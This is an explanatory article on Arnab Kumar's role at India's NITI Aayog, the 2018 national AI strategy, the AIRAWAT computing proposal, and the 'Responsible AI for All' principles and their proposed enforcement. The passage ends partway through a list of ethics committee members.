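# Arnab Kumar and NITI Aayog's "Responsible AI for All" framework

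## Arnab Kumar's work at NITI Aayog and his part in the AI papers

Arnab Kumar is an Indian technology executive who ran the Frontier Technologies practice at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, until sometime in 2020. There he helped write India's national strategy for artificial intelligence, which NITI Aayog published in June 2018 with the motto "AI for All". The strategy recommended that India draw up guidelines for "responsible AI". NITI Aayog produced those guidelines in 2021 as two papers titled "Responsible AI for All". Part 1, from February, sets out seven principles, and Part 2, from August, covers putting them into practice. A third paper, published in 2022, applies the principles to facial recognition.

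Kumar's name is on the 2018 strategy but on neither of the 2021 papers, which came out after he left NITI Aayog.

### What NITI Aayog can and cannot do

NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India, and *aayog* is Hindi for commission. It replaced the Planning Commission, which had drawn up India's five-year plans. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes it as the government's apex public policy think tank, which also brings the state governments into economic policy-making. The government chooses its members. In April 2026, a one-page Cabinet Secretariat notification, *Revised Composition of the National Institution for Transforming India* (2026), recorded the prime minister's approval of a new vice chairperson and several new full-time members and appointed them "until further orders".

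That closeness to the prime minister gets NITI Aayog's papers attention in Delhi, but they have no legal force, and companies and government departments can disregard them without breaking any rule. NITI Aayog only advises, and its recommendations take effect only if a ministry, a regulator or Parliament acts on them. Its officials wrote the AI papers with this in mind. In the introduction to the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the chief executive at the time, Amitabh Kant, called the document a discussion paper and an "essential pre-read". He added that it had "consciously avoided" specifics such as execution and cost because those needed wider consultation first. The draft of the responsible AI framework that went out for comment two years later, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), opened with a disclaimer that its content did not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's own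 views. Kant ended his introduction to the *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), the paper with the seven principles, with the hope that it would start a dialogue.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs India's national AI programme and has more direct power over AI than NITI Aayog does. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the AI industry, NITI Aayog tries to set the agenda through principles and strategies, while MeitY leads on policy and regulation. The institute considers the overall result fragmented, with several agencies issuing different kinds of policy.

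The division between NITI Aayog and MeitY was less settled when Kumar was in government. In the budget speech for 2018–19, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog, not MeitY, the task of establishing a national programme on AI, which led to the 2018 strategy. Officials from both bodies spoke for the government on AI. ICRIER, an economic policy institute in Delhi, held a consultation on the subject, *Society 5.0 and Artificial Intelligence with a Human Face* (2019), in New Delhi on 3 December 2019. B. K. Murthy of MeitY gave the first keynote and Kumar gave the second. MeitY later commented on the responsible AI framework too, though only as one of several departments and regulators, including the central bank, whose comments NITI Aayog acknowledged in both parts.

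### Kumar's career

Kumar worked in software and investment banking before moving into policy. The fullest account of his career is *Arnab Kumar*, a speaker biography from Salzburg Global, a non-profit that runs international seminars. He led product teams in three places for the software company Oracle, then worked for Deutsche Bank in New York, Hong Kong and Singapore, mostly on deals involving financial and technology companies. Salzburg Global says he helped raise more than $20 billion. A second biography, also titled *Arnab Kumar*, from TERI, an Indian research institute on energy and the environment, gives the figure as more than $30 billion for what seems to be the same work. He studied at the Birla Institute of Technology in Mesra, the Indian School of Business and Columbia Business School, and held a Chevening fellowship, a British government award, in 2019.

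Kumar first worked at NITI Aayog as founding manager of the Atal Innovation Mission, a government scheme to encourage invention and start-ups. He worked out the strategy for its school workshops, called "tinkering labs", and for a fund for early-stage technology. He then set up the Frontier Technologies practice and led its work on AI, financial technology and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Neither biography gives dates for these moves.

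The practice was broad, and most of its projects were meant to put a technology into use. One was an "imaging biobank" for cancer, which TERI describes as a planned database of annotated radiology and pathology images from India, matched with clinical data so that researchers could train predictive tools on the cancers common in the country. Another used blockchain and connected sensors to track subsidised fertiliser through its supply chain, and a similar project dealt with pharmaceuticals. Kumar also worked on a healthcare AI partnership with the United Kingdom, helped draft a national e-commerce policy, wrote draft guidelines on crowdfunding and was preparing a national plan for blockchain. According to Salzburg Global, he was also designing the proposed national AI programme, which had a planned cost of $1 billion. Both biographies mention the 2018 strategy prominently, but neither lists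 any work on AI ethics or on guidelines for responsible AI, which is relevant to the question of who wrote the framework.

Outside policy circles, Kumar is best known for Aarogya Setu, India's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, a project from the spring of 2020. MediaNama, an Indian publication on technology policy, wrote that he "had spearheaded" it at NITI Aayog. His profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, credits him with both conceiving the app and leading its development.

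He later worked in business, first at Prosus, a technology investment group, as its director for fintech investments and strategy in India. No public account gives the date he joined. He then moved to Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. CoinDesk (2022) listed him among the company's recent hires in India on 15 June, and Inc42, which covers Indian start-ups, gave his title as director for India market expansion. Coinbase had opened its trading service in India on 7 April 2022, but within three days it had switched off payments through UPI, the country's instant payment system. Its chief executive attributed this to informal pressure from the central bank.

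Kumar's most recent recorded post is director of business development for India and South Asia at Uber. Autocar Pro reported the appointment on 24 August 2023 in *Uber appoints Arnab Kumar as Director of Business Development for India*. An undated page on The Org gives July as his start date and still lists him in the job.

### The names on the papers

NITI Aayog's AI papers list no authors on their covers. Each finished paper instead has an acknowledgements page with nearly the same wording: certain staff members "have made valuable contributions" in writing it. These pages are the best available evidence of who worked on the papers.

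| Paper | Date | Staff credited with the writing | Acknowledgements signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | 4 June 2018 | Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan, Tanay Mahindru | Anna Roy |
| AIRAWAT paper | January 2020 | Arnab Kumar, Tanay Mahindru, Ira Saxena | Anna Roy |
| Draft of the responsible AI framework | July 2020 | Nobody | No acknowledgements; comments to Anna Roy |
| Part 1 | February 2021 | Rohit Satish, Tanay Mahindru | Anna Roy |
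| Part 2 | August 2021 | Rohit Satish, Preeti Syal | Anna Roy |

The 2018 strategy lists Kumar's name first of four. The names are not in alphabetical order, so his place probably reflects seniority or his share of the work, although the page does not explain it. Three other colleagues supplied "inputs". There was also considerable outside help. Roy thanked the Wadhwani Institute for AI, a researcher at MIT, Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey, among others, and singled out the consultancy Accenture for a special contribution to producing the report. "Co-author", the word used in both of Kumar's biographies, seems a fair description of his part, while "author" would overstate it.

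Kumar is again named first in NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT*, which proposed a shared computing facility for Indian AI researchers and start-ups. Roy introduced it as the first of a series of "approach papers", each meant to turn one recommendation of the 2018 strategy into a detailed plan. Responsible AI was another of those recommendations, and Part 1 and Part 2 are also approach papers, continuing work that Kumar helped begin.

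By then other people were writing the papers. Part 1 credits Satish and Mahindru. It also names the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as "knowledge partner" and thanks two of the centre's staff, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Arunima Sarkar, along with more than a dozen outside experts and organisations. Microsoft arranged the legal advice. Part 2 has the firmest attribution of the papers because NITI Aayog's website lists two names in the document's author field, so it can be cited as Satish and Syal (2021), *Approach Document for India*. The same field for Part 1 lists only the name of an administrator's account.

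Two people, Mahindru and Roy, are connected to every paper in the series. Mahindru helped write the 2018 strategy, the AIRAWAT paper and Part 1, and is among those Roy thanked in Part 2. Roy signed the acknowledgements of all four finished papers, first as NITI Aayog's adviser for industry and later as senior adviser, and the public sent comments on the draft to her address. If the responsible AI framework had to be credited to a single official, the case for Roy would be much stronger than the case for Kumar.

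### When Kumar left

No announcement of Kumar's departure has surfaced, but other records place it between the end of April and October 2020, at least four months before Part 1 appeared. He was in post when he gave the keynote at ICRIER on 3 December 2019 and when MediaNama interviewed him about Aarogya Setu on 27 April 2020. In October 2020 MediaNama looked back at that interview and called him "the then Program Director", which in Indian usage means that he no longer held the job.

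Two online biographies still call Kumar program director at NITI Aayog, but neither is evidence that he was there in 2021. Salzburg Global's is marked as last updated in September 2025, when he had been at Uber for about two years, so the update cannot have included his job title. TERI's also uses the old title and has no date.

Kumar's role before he left is harder to determine, because work on the framework had already started. The World Economic Forum's article *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020) traces the project to a consultation workshop in December 2019. NITI Aayog's staff then wrote a draft, presented it to AI ethics experts from several countries on 21 July 2020 and opened it to public comment. This draft already contained the same list of risks as Part 1, which was published seven months later, and the same seven principles, with the same names and in the same order.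 So the core of the framework took shape between December 2019 and July 2020, and Kumar ran the practice that dealt with AI for most of that period.

The records of the two events do not show that Kumar had a part in the draft. In August 2020 SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi, filed a request under India's freedom of information law to find out whom NITI Aayog had consulted, and published the answer as *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*. The workshop was held on 13 December 2019, ten days after Kumar's keynote at ICRIER, and its speakers were Sanjay Sharma of Accenture, Amit Sethi of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court lawyer. The speakers at the July meeting were John Havens of the engineering association IEEE and Gary Marchant, a law professor from Arizona. Kumar is not among the speakers at either event or mentioned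 in the World Economic Forum's article, and the draft names no authors.

A list of speakers is weak evidence of which civil servants attended. Kumar may have been at the workshop, and he may have read or commented on early drafts. He may also have already left NITI Aayog by July 2020. The acknowledgements in the finished papers are stronger evidence. In Part 2, Roy thanks Mahindru, a colleague who had helped with the previous paper but was not one of the writers of this one. Neither part has a similar acknowledgement for Kumar. If he did contribute, either his contribution was slight or NITI Aayog chose not to record it.

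The documents show that Kumar helped write the strategy that called for guidelines on responsible AI, and that he led NITI Aayog's AI work while colleagues began to prepare them. Nothing on record shows that he wrote the principles or the plan for enforcing them, and the papers do not support calling "Responsible AI for All" Kumar's framework.

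## The 2018 national AI strategy and the plan for shared computing

NITI Aayog published its strategy four months after the budget speech that called for a national AI programme, and much of the document is an argument about where public money should go. Accenture, which also helped produce the report, supplied its main estimate, that AI could raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. Companies will pursue that growth anyway, so to justify a government programme, the officials had to explain what companies would not do on their own.

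### Five sectors and a "garage"

NITI Aayog observed that companies adopt AI where it raises revenue, as Indian banks and manufacturers were already doing. McKinsey had placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI could create, and NITI Aayog thought this was a likely reason private investors stayed away. It still saw a role for government, because when a farmer gets better advice or a village gets earlier diagnoses, much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that sold the tool. Economists call this an externality, and it leads firms to invest less than would be best for the country. NITI Aayog therefore chose five sectors for government to lead: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation.

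The argument fits health and farming better than transport. The strategy acknowledges that driverless vehicles made no economic sense in India because drivers cost so little per kilometre. It instead recommends research on driver-assistance technology, partly to reduce road deaths and partly because India could export the vehicles, though carmakers could identify that export market without the state's help.

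NITI Aayog then listed what held India back: scarce data, weak research, too few trained people, high costs combined with low awareness, unclear rules on privacy and ethics, and patent law that gave little incentive to invent. India had 386 of the world's roughly 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, and leading researchers estimated that fewer than 50 people in the country did serious work in the field. Indian AI start-ups raised $87 million in 2017, while Chinese start-ups raised more than $28 billion.

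With numbers like these, India could not plausibly promise to invent the next generation of AI. The strategy instead proposes to turn India's late start into an advantage by adapting existing technology to Indian conditions and then selling the results to countries with similar problems, an approach it calls the "AI garage". A tool for early diagnosis of tuberculosis, once refined in India, could be used in South East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog estimated that solving for India meant solving for 40% or more of the world, but it offered no evidence that such tools work well in other countries. It acknowledged that farming tools would need to be adapted to each country's climate, which is a large part of the work.

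### From research centre to marketplace

Two kinds of institution would do the research. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would sit inside leading universities and work on basic problems, such as how to learn accurately from small data sets or how to explain a system's output. They would use public grants, doctoral students and professors recruited from abroad to develop new methods. Universities would apply for CORE status. NITI Aayog estimated the cost at Rs 50–100 crore per centre (a crore is ten million).

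International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by industry, would turn those methods into products, starting with the five priority sectors. Each would have a corporate partner and Rs 200–500 crore of seed money from government and business for its first five years. In return, the company would get good training data, computing facilities and possibly an ownership stake. A holding body, ICTAI Inc., with a private-sector majority, would choose which centres to fund. It would also run "moonshot" projects on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, with fixed end dates and the freedom to shut down failing projects.

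The third piece was a National AI Marketplace with separate sections for data, annotation (labelling data so that a machine can learn from it) and finished models. If an ICTAI wanted to build the tuberculosis tool, a chain of diagnostic centres would get its patients' consent and offer their chest X-rays for sale. Radiologists would label the images through the annotation section, and several people would check each one. The ICTAI would train a model on the labelled images, using methods from a CORE, and hospitals would pay for each scan the model analysed.

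The scheme relied heavily on a blockchain ledger to trace each data set and discourage resale. A ledger records only the sales that people enter in it, so it cannot stop a buyer from copying a file and selling it elsewhere. The strategy itself notes that a copy is worth as much as the original. NITI Aayog also did not settle who would build the marketplace. It wrote that government was not equipped to build it and should stick to enabling regulations, but in the next paragraph suggested that government might make a first version.

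The centres were slow to appear. In September 2020 a member of the upper house of Parliament asked about them. The minister's reply, in the Rajya Sabha's *National strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020), named no centre that had opened and cited a science ministry programme that would follow the strategy's recommendations. Centres similar to the ICTAIs came later under another name. According to NDTV's *Government Cuts Funding To AICTE By 61% In Two Years*, the government has approved AI centres of excellence in health, sustainable cities and agriculture, with Rs 990 crore until 2027–28, and the 2025–26 budget announced a Rs 500 crore centre for education. These centres cover four of the five sectors, at about the cost per centre that NITI Aayog had suggested.

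### The ethics chapter

The later principles grew out of the strategy's chapter on ethics, privacy and security, which is only about five pages long. NITI Aayog began the chapter by defending algorithms, pointing out that human officials, regulators and judges are biased too, and that handing some of their decisions to software might reduce discrimination. Even so, it wanted much higher standards for AI tools.

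In the chapter's discussion of fairness, NITI Aayog rejected the view, which it attributed to most developers, that decisions based on data are neutral. Existing data may carry old biases, which may have become entrenched over time. Its modest remedy was to identify the biases in each use of AI, assess their effect and look for ways to reduce them. NITI Aayog called this approach "reactive" and saw it as a stopgap until researchers found something better.

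On transparency, the strategy asked for explanations rather than source code, arguing that few customers could read the code. It also raised the concern that people who knew exactly what a system measured would change their behaviour to suit it. Both points have some force when the reader is a customer, but much less when the reader is an auditor or an expert witness, who could read the code and has good reason to.

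Privacy gets the most detail. India had no general data protection law in 2018, but a government committee under Justice Srikrishna was drafting one. NITI Aayog endorsed the committee's seven principles, which included informed consent, collecting no more data than necessary, and deterrent penalties. It also called for sector-specific rules, self-regulation, a public awareness campaign, and research into techniques such as differential privacy, a mathematical way of releasing statistics about a group that reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data was included.

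The chapter proposes ethics councils for enforcement, one at each research centre, which would jointly define standard practice and monitor whether the centres followed it. The model was the charter of OpenAI, the American AI company. The councils would not have covered a bank or a police force that bought its software elsewhere.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The liability proposals come under the heading of security, and NITI Aayog introduced them cautiously as "one possible framework". There are four.

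- **Negligence instead of strict liability.** A developer would pay for damage only if it had been careless. Developers would assess possible damage themselves at every stage of building a model.
- **Safe harbours.** The law would remove or limit liability for developers who had taken "appropriate steps to design, test, monitor, and improve the AI product".
- **Proportionate shares.** Each party at fault would pay its own share of the damages, especially where someone had used the AI in an unexpected or prohibited way.
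- **Actual harm.** Nobody could sue over speculative damage or a fear of future damage.

Suppose the tuberculosis tool misses the disease in one patient. Treatment starts months late, and the patient loses Rs 1 million in wages and medical bills. Under strict liability, the patient has to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the loss, and the developer then pays however careful it was. Under negligence, the patient must also show a lack of reasonable care, for instance that the developer never tested the tool on images from the older X-ray machines in district hospitals. If the developer did run that test, the claim probably fails and the patient bears the whole loss. Under a safe harbour, the developer's test records could be enough to limit or end the case.

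Now suppose the hospital was also careless, and a court puts 60% of the blame on the developer and 40% on the hospital. With proportionate shares, the developer owes Rs 600,000 and the hospital Rs 400,000. If the hospital has gone bankrupt, the patient does not receive its share. Under joint and several liability, the rule NITI Aayog wanted to avoid, the patient could collect the full Rs 1 million from the developer, which could then pursue the hospital for its share. Under the actual-harm rule, patients whose scans the same faulty tool had read but who turned out to be healthy could not sue over the worry.

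All four proposals favour the developer. There is a case for this in a country with too few AI companies, because a small firm may not build a diagnostic tool for poor districts if one missed diagnosis could ruin the firm. But a negligence rule would require the patient to prove that the developer was careless, and according to the same chapter, people can see only the data that goes into most AI systems and the results that come out. Even the developer may be unable to explain how the product works.

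NITI Aayog argued for the approach by analogy with aviation, which became safe because investigators studied every crash to find the part that failed, not just someone to blame. Airlines are an awkward example for a negligence rule, though, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international flights, requires them to compensate injured passengers up to a fixed limit without proof of fault.

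### What the Centre for Internet and Society objected to

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian digital rights research group, published a detailed response in 2018, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed the strategy as a step towards a national policy and discussed what they found missing. The strategy's text supports some of their objections better than others.

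Abraham and colleagues' best point was that India should discuss safe harbours only after it had standards for testing and quality assurance in fields such as healthcare and autonomous transport. The strategy never defines the "appropriate steps" that would earn protection, so a developer could have claimed protection for whatever tests it ran. The critics were also right that the chapter has no regulatory tools against unfairness, such as certification or discrimination impact assessments, and does not require a human to supervise dangerous systems.

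They also objected to the description of India as an "ideal test-bed", which appears in the strategy's introduction. Elsewhere, the strategy calls the country a "perfect 'playground'" for companies developing products. India's data protection law was still in draft, so the people on whom companies tried those products would have had little protection. The text also supports the objection to surveillance. The smart cities section recommends gathering information from social media to predict what might "disrupt public peace". It also credits AI safety systems with a 27% fall in crime in Surat, though a fall after the systems were installed does not show that they caused it.

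The critics overstated the strategy's gaps on privacy. They wrote that it did not engage with a right to explanation or discuss data minimisation, but it briefly mentions both. It cites as a benchmark the French legal right to an explanation of official decisions made by algorithm, and it includes minimisation among the seven principles it endorses. The omission of manufacturing and services, which the critics called an oversight, was a deliberate though disputable choice. NITI Aayog had explained that it was leaving out sectors where private investment would be enough.

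### The case for a national AI computer

AIRAWAT began as a one-page box in the 2018 strategy, credited to the chip-maker Nvidia. The 2020 paper that Kumar helped write expanded it into a full proposal. Training an AI model means running through the same large body of data repeatedly, adjusting the model slightly each time. This work mostly reads data, whereas conventional supercomputers are designed for scientific work like weather simulation, which mostly writes it. India's supercomputers were also running at full capacity, and only two ranked among the world's 500 fastest in November 2019, down from five 18 months earlier.

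NITI Aayog considered and rejected three alternatives. The design of the existing machines did not allow them to be upgraded. Several small facilities would duplicate overheads and could not support large projects. Renting from commercial clouds such as Amazon's raised concerns about unpredictable costs and users losing control of their data. That left one large central facility, which the government would pay for as a public good, much as it had backed the payments network UPI.

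The proposed capacity was more than 100 "AI petaflops". A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an AI petaflop counts the quick, low-precision calculations that are sufficient for neural networks. NITI Aayog expected this capacity to exceed that of India's top 20 supercomputers combined and to put the country level with Europe and Japan. The comparison with Japan conflicts with the paper's appendix, which lists Japan's machine for the same purpose, ABCI, at 550 AI petaflops, more than five times as much.

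Researchers, students, start-ups and government bodies would have access to the facility through the cloud, over the network that already linked India's universities. An inter-ministerial task force would approve the rules on access, the prices for non-research use and the largest projects. A senior academic at the host institution would draft those rules and approve smaller projects, while a chief operating officer ran the facility day to day. Universities would compete to host it, and a contractor chosen by open tender would build and maintain it. NITI Aayog thought the facility could be ready six months after receiving funding.

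### What the Rs 7,500 crore was for

Press reports conflict on how much AIRAWAT would cost. Analytics India Magazine put the cost of AIRAWAT and its accompanying infrastructure at Rs 7,500 crore over three years. But Business Today's *Niti Aayog pushes for Rs 7,500-crore proposal for AI platform, research institutes* (2019) reported that the same sum would also cover five COREs and 20 ICTAIs, and Entrackr, a start-up news site, reported the same.

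NITI Aayog's own papers show that the second reading is right. The AIRAWAT paper gives no total. It lists the items to pay for and leaves their prices to NITI Aayog's planned bidding process. The 2018 strategy does price the centres. At those rates, five COREs would cost Rs 250–500 crore and 20 ICTAIs Rs 4,000–10,000 crore, some of it from business. A request for Rs 7,500 crore fits a package of that size but is too large for a single computer. Japan raised $172 million (about Rs 1,200 crore at 2019 exchange rates) for ABCI, including its prototype and data centre. At Rs 7,500 crore, AIRAWAT alone would have cost six times as much for less than a fifth of the capacity. The request was also worth a little over $1 billion, which matches the figure for the whole national programme in Kumar's Salzburg Global biography.

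The finance ministry approved NITI Aayog's proposal, as Roychoudhury and Alawadhi reported in Business Standard (*Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*). Electronics For You, citing the same newspaper, put the approved amount at Rs 7,000 crore up to 2024–25. But a dispute between NITI Aayog and MeitY over which of them would run the programme held it up. Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (2019) reported that the government had set up a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to settle the dispute. MeitY won, according to industry sources cited in a trade press report, *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission*, and NITI Aayog was left to help with planning. The minister's reply in the Rajya Sabha shows that by September 2020 MeitY was taking the request to the cabinet.

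### What India built

MeitY paid for the machine now called AIRAWAT. It is in Pune at C-DAC, the government's centre for advanced computing, although NITI Aayog had recommended a university. BW Businessworld's *C-DAC’s AI Supercomputer ‘AIRAWAT’ Ranks 75th In Top 500 Supercomputing List* gives its capacity as 200 AI petaflops, twice the minimum in the proposal, or 410 when joined to an existing C-DAC system. The joined system reached 8.5 petaflops on the conventional high-precision test. India's five fastest computers in 2019 had reached about 9 between them, so the joined system could have outperformed the top 20 combined, as hoped, only in AI petaflops.

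The plan for shared access stayed mostly intact. Governance Now's *India's ‘AIRAWAT’ ranks 75th in top 500 Supercomputing List* described a common platform for research centres, laboratories, industry and start-ups, with the first start-ups already joining. Officials called the machine a proof of concept. An answer in the Rajya Sabha in August 2024 still used that term and added that the machine could grow to 1,000 AI petaflops. Meanwhile, other countries kept building supercomputers. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* lists C-DAC's best-placed system at 75th in June 2023, 162nd in June 2025, 188th in November 2025 and 211th in June 2026.

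By then the government had moved on to a larger plan, the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024, according to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024). Expert groups had recommended expanding computing through partnerships with private companies. ThePrint reports that the mission has a budget of Rs 10,371 crore over five years. It is to pay for 10,000 shared graphics processors, which users rent at subsidised prices, as well as Indian-language models, scholarships and an AI marketplace, which the 2018 strategy had also proposed. ABCI got its 550 AI petaflops from 4,352 processors. At that rate, 10,000 processors would supply more than 1,200 AI petaflops, about twelve times what NITI Aayog asked for in 2020, and newer chips would supply more.

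Spending has lagged far behind the plan. In 2024–25 the mission spent Rs 19.24 crore of a revised budget of Rs 173 crore, about 11%, according to parliamentary committee figures reported by ThePrint. The cabinet had approved the mission only weeks before that financial year began, which may excuse a slow start. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* reports that the committee also objected to the government's decision to halve the mission's allocation for 2026–27.

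## The seven principles and how they were to be enforced

NITI Aayog began Part 1 with cases in which AI had gone wrong and sorted the risks into two groups. The seven systems considerations are risks that a particular AI system poses to the people it makes decisions about. The two societal considerations, job losses and propaganda targeted using psychological profiles, are wider effects that can reach people who never deal with the system.

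### From cases to principles

The first two systems considerations concern opaque systems. In one experiment, a program that distinguished wolves from huskies did well in testing, but researchers found that it relied on the background of each photograph, not the animal. Doctors had trouble with individual decisions made by IBM's Watson for Oncology. They learned nothing when it agreed with them and assumed it was wrong when it disagreed, so many hospitals stopped using it.

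The third consideration is bias. Amazon tested a recruiting tool that learned to rate men higher from ten years of mostly male applications. The fourth is wrongful exclusion from services, and the fifth is accountability. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, it was hard to say whether the safety driver, the company's testing group or the technology was to blame. The sixth is privacy. Researchers have used a trained model to work out whether a given person's medical record was in its training data. The seventh is security. Other researchers slightly altered a picture of a panda, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

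Most of these cases come from abroad. The Indian system that NITI Aayog examined most closely, which detects fraud in public health insurance, appears as an example of good practice.

To judge such harms, NITI Aayog used constitutional morality, the Indian Supreme Court's doctrine that the Constitution's values override prevailing social morality. It cited two cases on the criminal ban on gay sex, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, and attributed both to the Supreme Court, but the Delhi High Court decided *Naz Foundation* in 2009. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2013 and did not strike down the ban until *Navtej Johar* in 2018.

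Under constitutional morality, common practice does not justify denying someone a right. The doctrine suits AI because a model trained on past decisions tends to repeat whatever most people did, and its developer can then defend it as an accurate reflection of society. Amazon's tool, for example, did reflect how the company had hired.

NITI Aayog listed the relevant parts of the Constitution and the seven principles separately, so the last column of this table matches them by subject.

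| Principle | What it requires | Constitutional basis named in Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | The system works as intended, its operators monitor it throughout its life, and people it harms get redress and compensation | None directly; the closest is Article 21, the right to life, which courts have extended to healthcare |
| Equality | People in the same relevant circumstances get the same treatment | Article 14, equality before the law |
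| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Nobody qualified loses an opportunity because of identity, and nobody unfairly loses services or benefits | Articles 15 and 16, against discrimination |
| Privacy and security | Training data stays private and secure, and only authorised people can use it | Article 21, from which the Supreme Court derived a right to privacy |
| Transparency | Developers record how the system works and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible" | Supreme Court rulings on transparent decision-making, including by private institutions |
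| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system answers for their own actions, assesses its risks and provides for complaints | The state's duty to answer to individuals and groups for its actions |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | AI promotes positive values and does not disturb social harmony | None |

NITI Aayog also cited Article 38, which directs the state to promote people's welfare and reduce inequality, and is relevant to job losses. It listed the article among the fundamental rights, but Article 38 is a directive principle, which courts cannot enforce.

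The constitutional basis is strongest where the government itself uses AI, because Articles 14, 16 and 21 mainly bind the state. A person rejected by a welfare department can go to court under Article 14, but someone rejected by a private lender generally has to rely on ordinary laws instead, such as consumer protection law. Part 1 addresses its principles to both kinds of organisation and gives this difference little emphasis.

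The seventh principle fits poorly with the reasoning behind the others. Constitutional morality protects minorities when the majority objects to them, but a majority can easily describe what it dislikes as a threat to social harmony, as opponents of *Navtej Johar* could have done. A principle that AI should "not disturb in any way social harmony" could therefore justify suppressing the people the doctrine is supposed to protect.

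Part 1 covers only "narrow AI", systems designed to solve specific problems that would normally need an expert. NITI Aayog explicitly excluded artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. This limit was reasonable for a paper about loan decisions and cancer screening, but general-purpose chatbots, which became popular less than two years later, are hard to classify as either narrow AI or artificial general intelligence.

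### An illustration: welfare for a million people

A state government might use an AI system to decide who qualifies for a food subsidy. If one million applicants are entitled to it and the system decides 99% of their cases correctly, it will still turn away 10,000 of them.

The figure could be worse if the 99% covers all applicants. Suppose 10 million people apply and only 1 million are entitled. The system then makes 100,000 mistakes. If every mistake is a wrongful rejection, one entitled person in ten goes without food aid, and the department can still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. NITI Aayog noted more generally, in its fourth systems consideration, that a system can score well on accuracy and fail on other measures.

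It also matters who the 10,000 are. Suppose 100,000 of the entitled people live in remote villages with patchy records, and the system wrongly rejects 5% of them, or 5,000 people. The other 5,000 mistakes fall among the remaining 900,000 people, an error rate of about 0.6%, so a villager is nine times as likely as anyone else to lose the subsidy.

The principle of inclusivity applies most directly because it covers unfair exclusion from benefits. Equality applies because two equally poor families get different decisions, and safety and reliability applies because the system does not do what the state bought it to do. Transparency and accountability also apply because a rejected family needs to know the reason and where to complain.

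A department that followed the self-assessment guide in Part 1 would catch much of this. Before buying the system, it would set up an ethics committee to assess the possible harm. It would write its fairness goals into the procurement document, weighing the social harm of wrongly including people against that of wrongly excluding them. It would check that the training data resembled the real population, then calculate error rates for separate groups, which would expose the problem in the villages. After launch, it would give rejected applicants a complaints channel that was easy to use and ideally free. Because the potential harm is high, they could also contest the decision and have a human take part in it.

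Using the guide was voluntary, though, and it had no pass mark. A department could record all 10,000 expected exclusions, decide that they were acceptable and go ahead.

The health insurance example is more useful here than the checklist. When that system flags a claim as suspicious, it sends its reasons to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The patient still gets treatment without delay, and only the hospital's payment is delayed. A food subsidy could work the same way, with families receiving rations until an official confirms the rejection. Far fewer people would then go hungry because of the system's mistakes, even though it would make just as many.

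### The machinery in Part 2

Part 2 was supposed to set out how the principles would be enforced. Satish and Syal adopted a rule, almost word for word, from Germany's Data Ethics Commission: the greater the potential for harm, the stricter the requirements and the further the regulator should intervene. They rejected a single set of rules for all AI because the risk depends on what a system does and where it is used.

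For low-risk uses, "Responsible AI for All" favored self-regulation, with ways for people to complain. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to cause harm, it called for the government to consider closer scrutiny and to make responsible practices compulsory. The food subsidy system would fall into this category. Where the risk was unknown, it suggested sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale while regulators watch, often with some rules relaxed. India's draft data protection bill included a sandbox for AI, but the government withdrew the bill in 2022.

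Sectoral regulators would continue to supervise AI in their own fields. In 2019, for example, SEBI, the securities regulator, had told brokers and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used so that it could build an inventory of them. Leaving AI to such regulators avoids giving companies conflicting instructions, but it works less well for uses that no regulator covers, such as software that screens job applicants.

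Government purchasing was probably the most practical way to enforce the principles, because it needed no new law. Private companies had helped develop most of the AI systems that the Indian government used, so a condition in its contracts would reach many of them. Satish and Syal recommended making responsible practices compulsory in such contracts and settling in advance who would be liable for violations. But in their chapter on government they warned against adding regulatory layers to an already slow procurement system, and they did not explain how departments could impose the new requirements without doing so.

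The Council for Ethics and Technology was to coordinate all this as an independent advisory body covering the whole digital sector, with members from ten fields, including computer science, law, civil society, industry and national security. It would draft model procurement documents, advise the states and help regulators write consistent rules. It would also work with the sectoral authorities to identify high-risk uses of AI.

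The Council was essential because Part 2 made obligations depend on risk but left the Council to decide which uses were risky. Until it existed, nobody could be sure who had to do what. Even once it was set up, it could only advise. Satish and Syal did not say who would appoint its members or pay for it.

### The ethics committees that disappeared

An earlier draft of Part 2, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* on enforcement, was more specific about who would check individual systems. Under this draft, each public body buying AI could set up an ethics committee that would be accountable for following the principles from purchase to daily operation. Deccan Herald reported that comments on the draft were due by 15 December, and the version on NITI Aayog's website extends the deadline to 15 January 2021.

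The committee would assess a system's likely harms and benefits, recommend whether to approve it and decide whether it needed an external audit. It would also make sure that people could complain cheaply and that the organisation protected whistleblowers, and it would keep a record of every review. The draft listed the members:

- a chairperson, responsible for the committee's independence
- a member secretary from the organisation itself
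- at least one data scientist or AI expert
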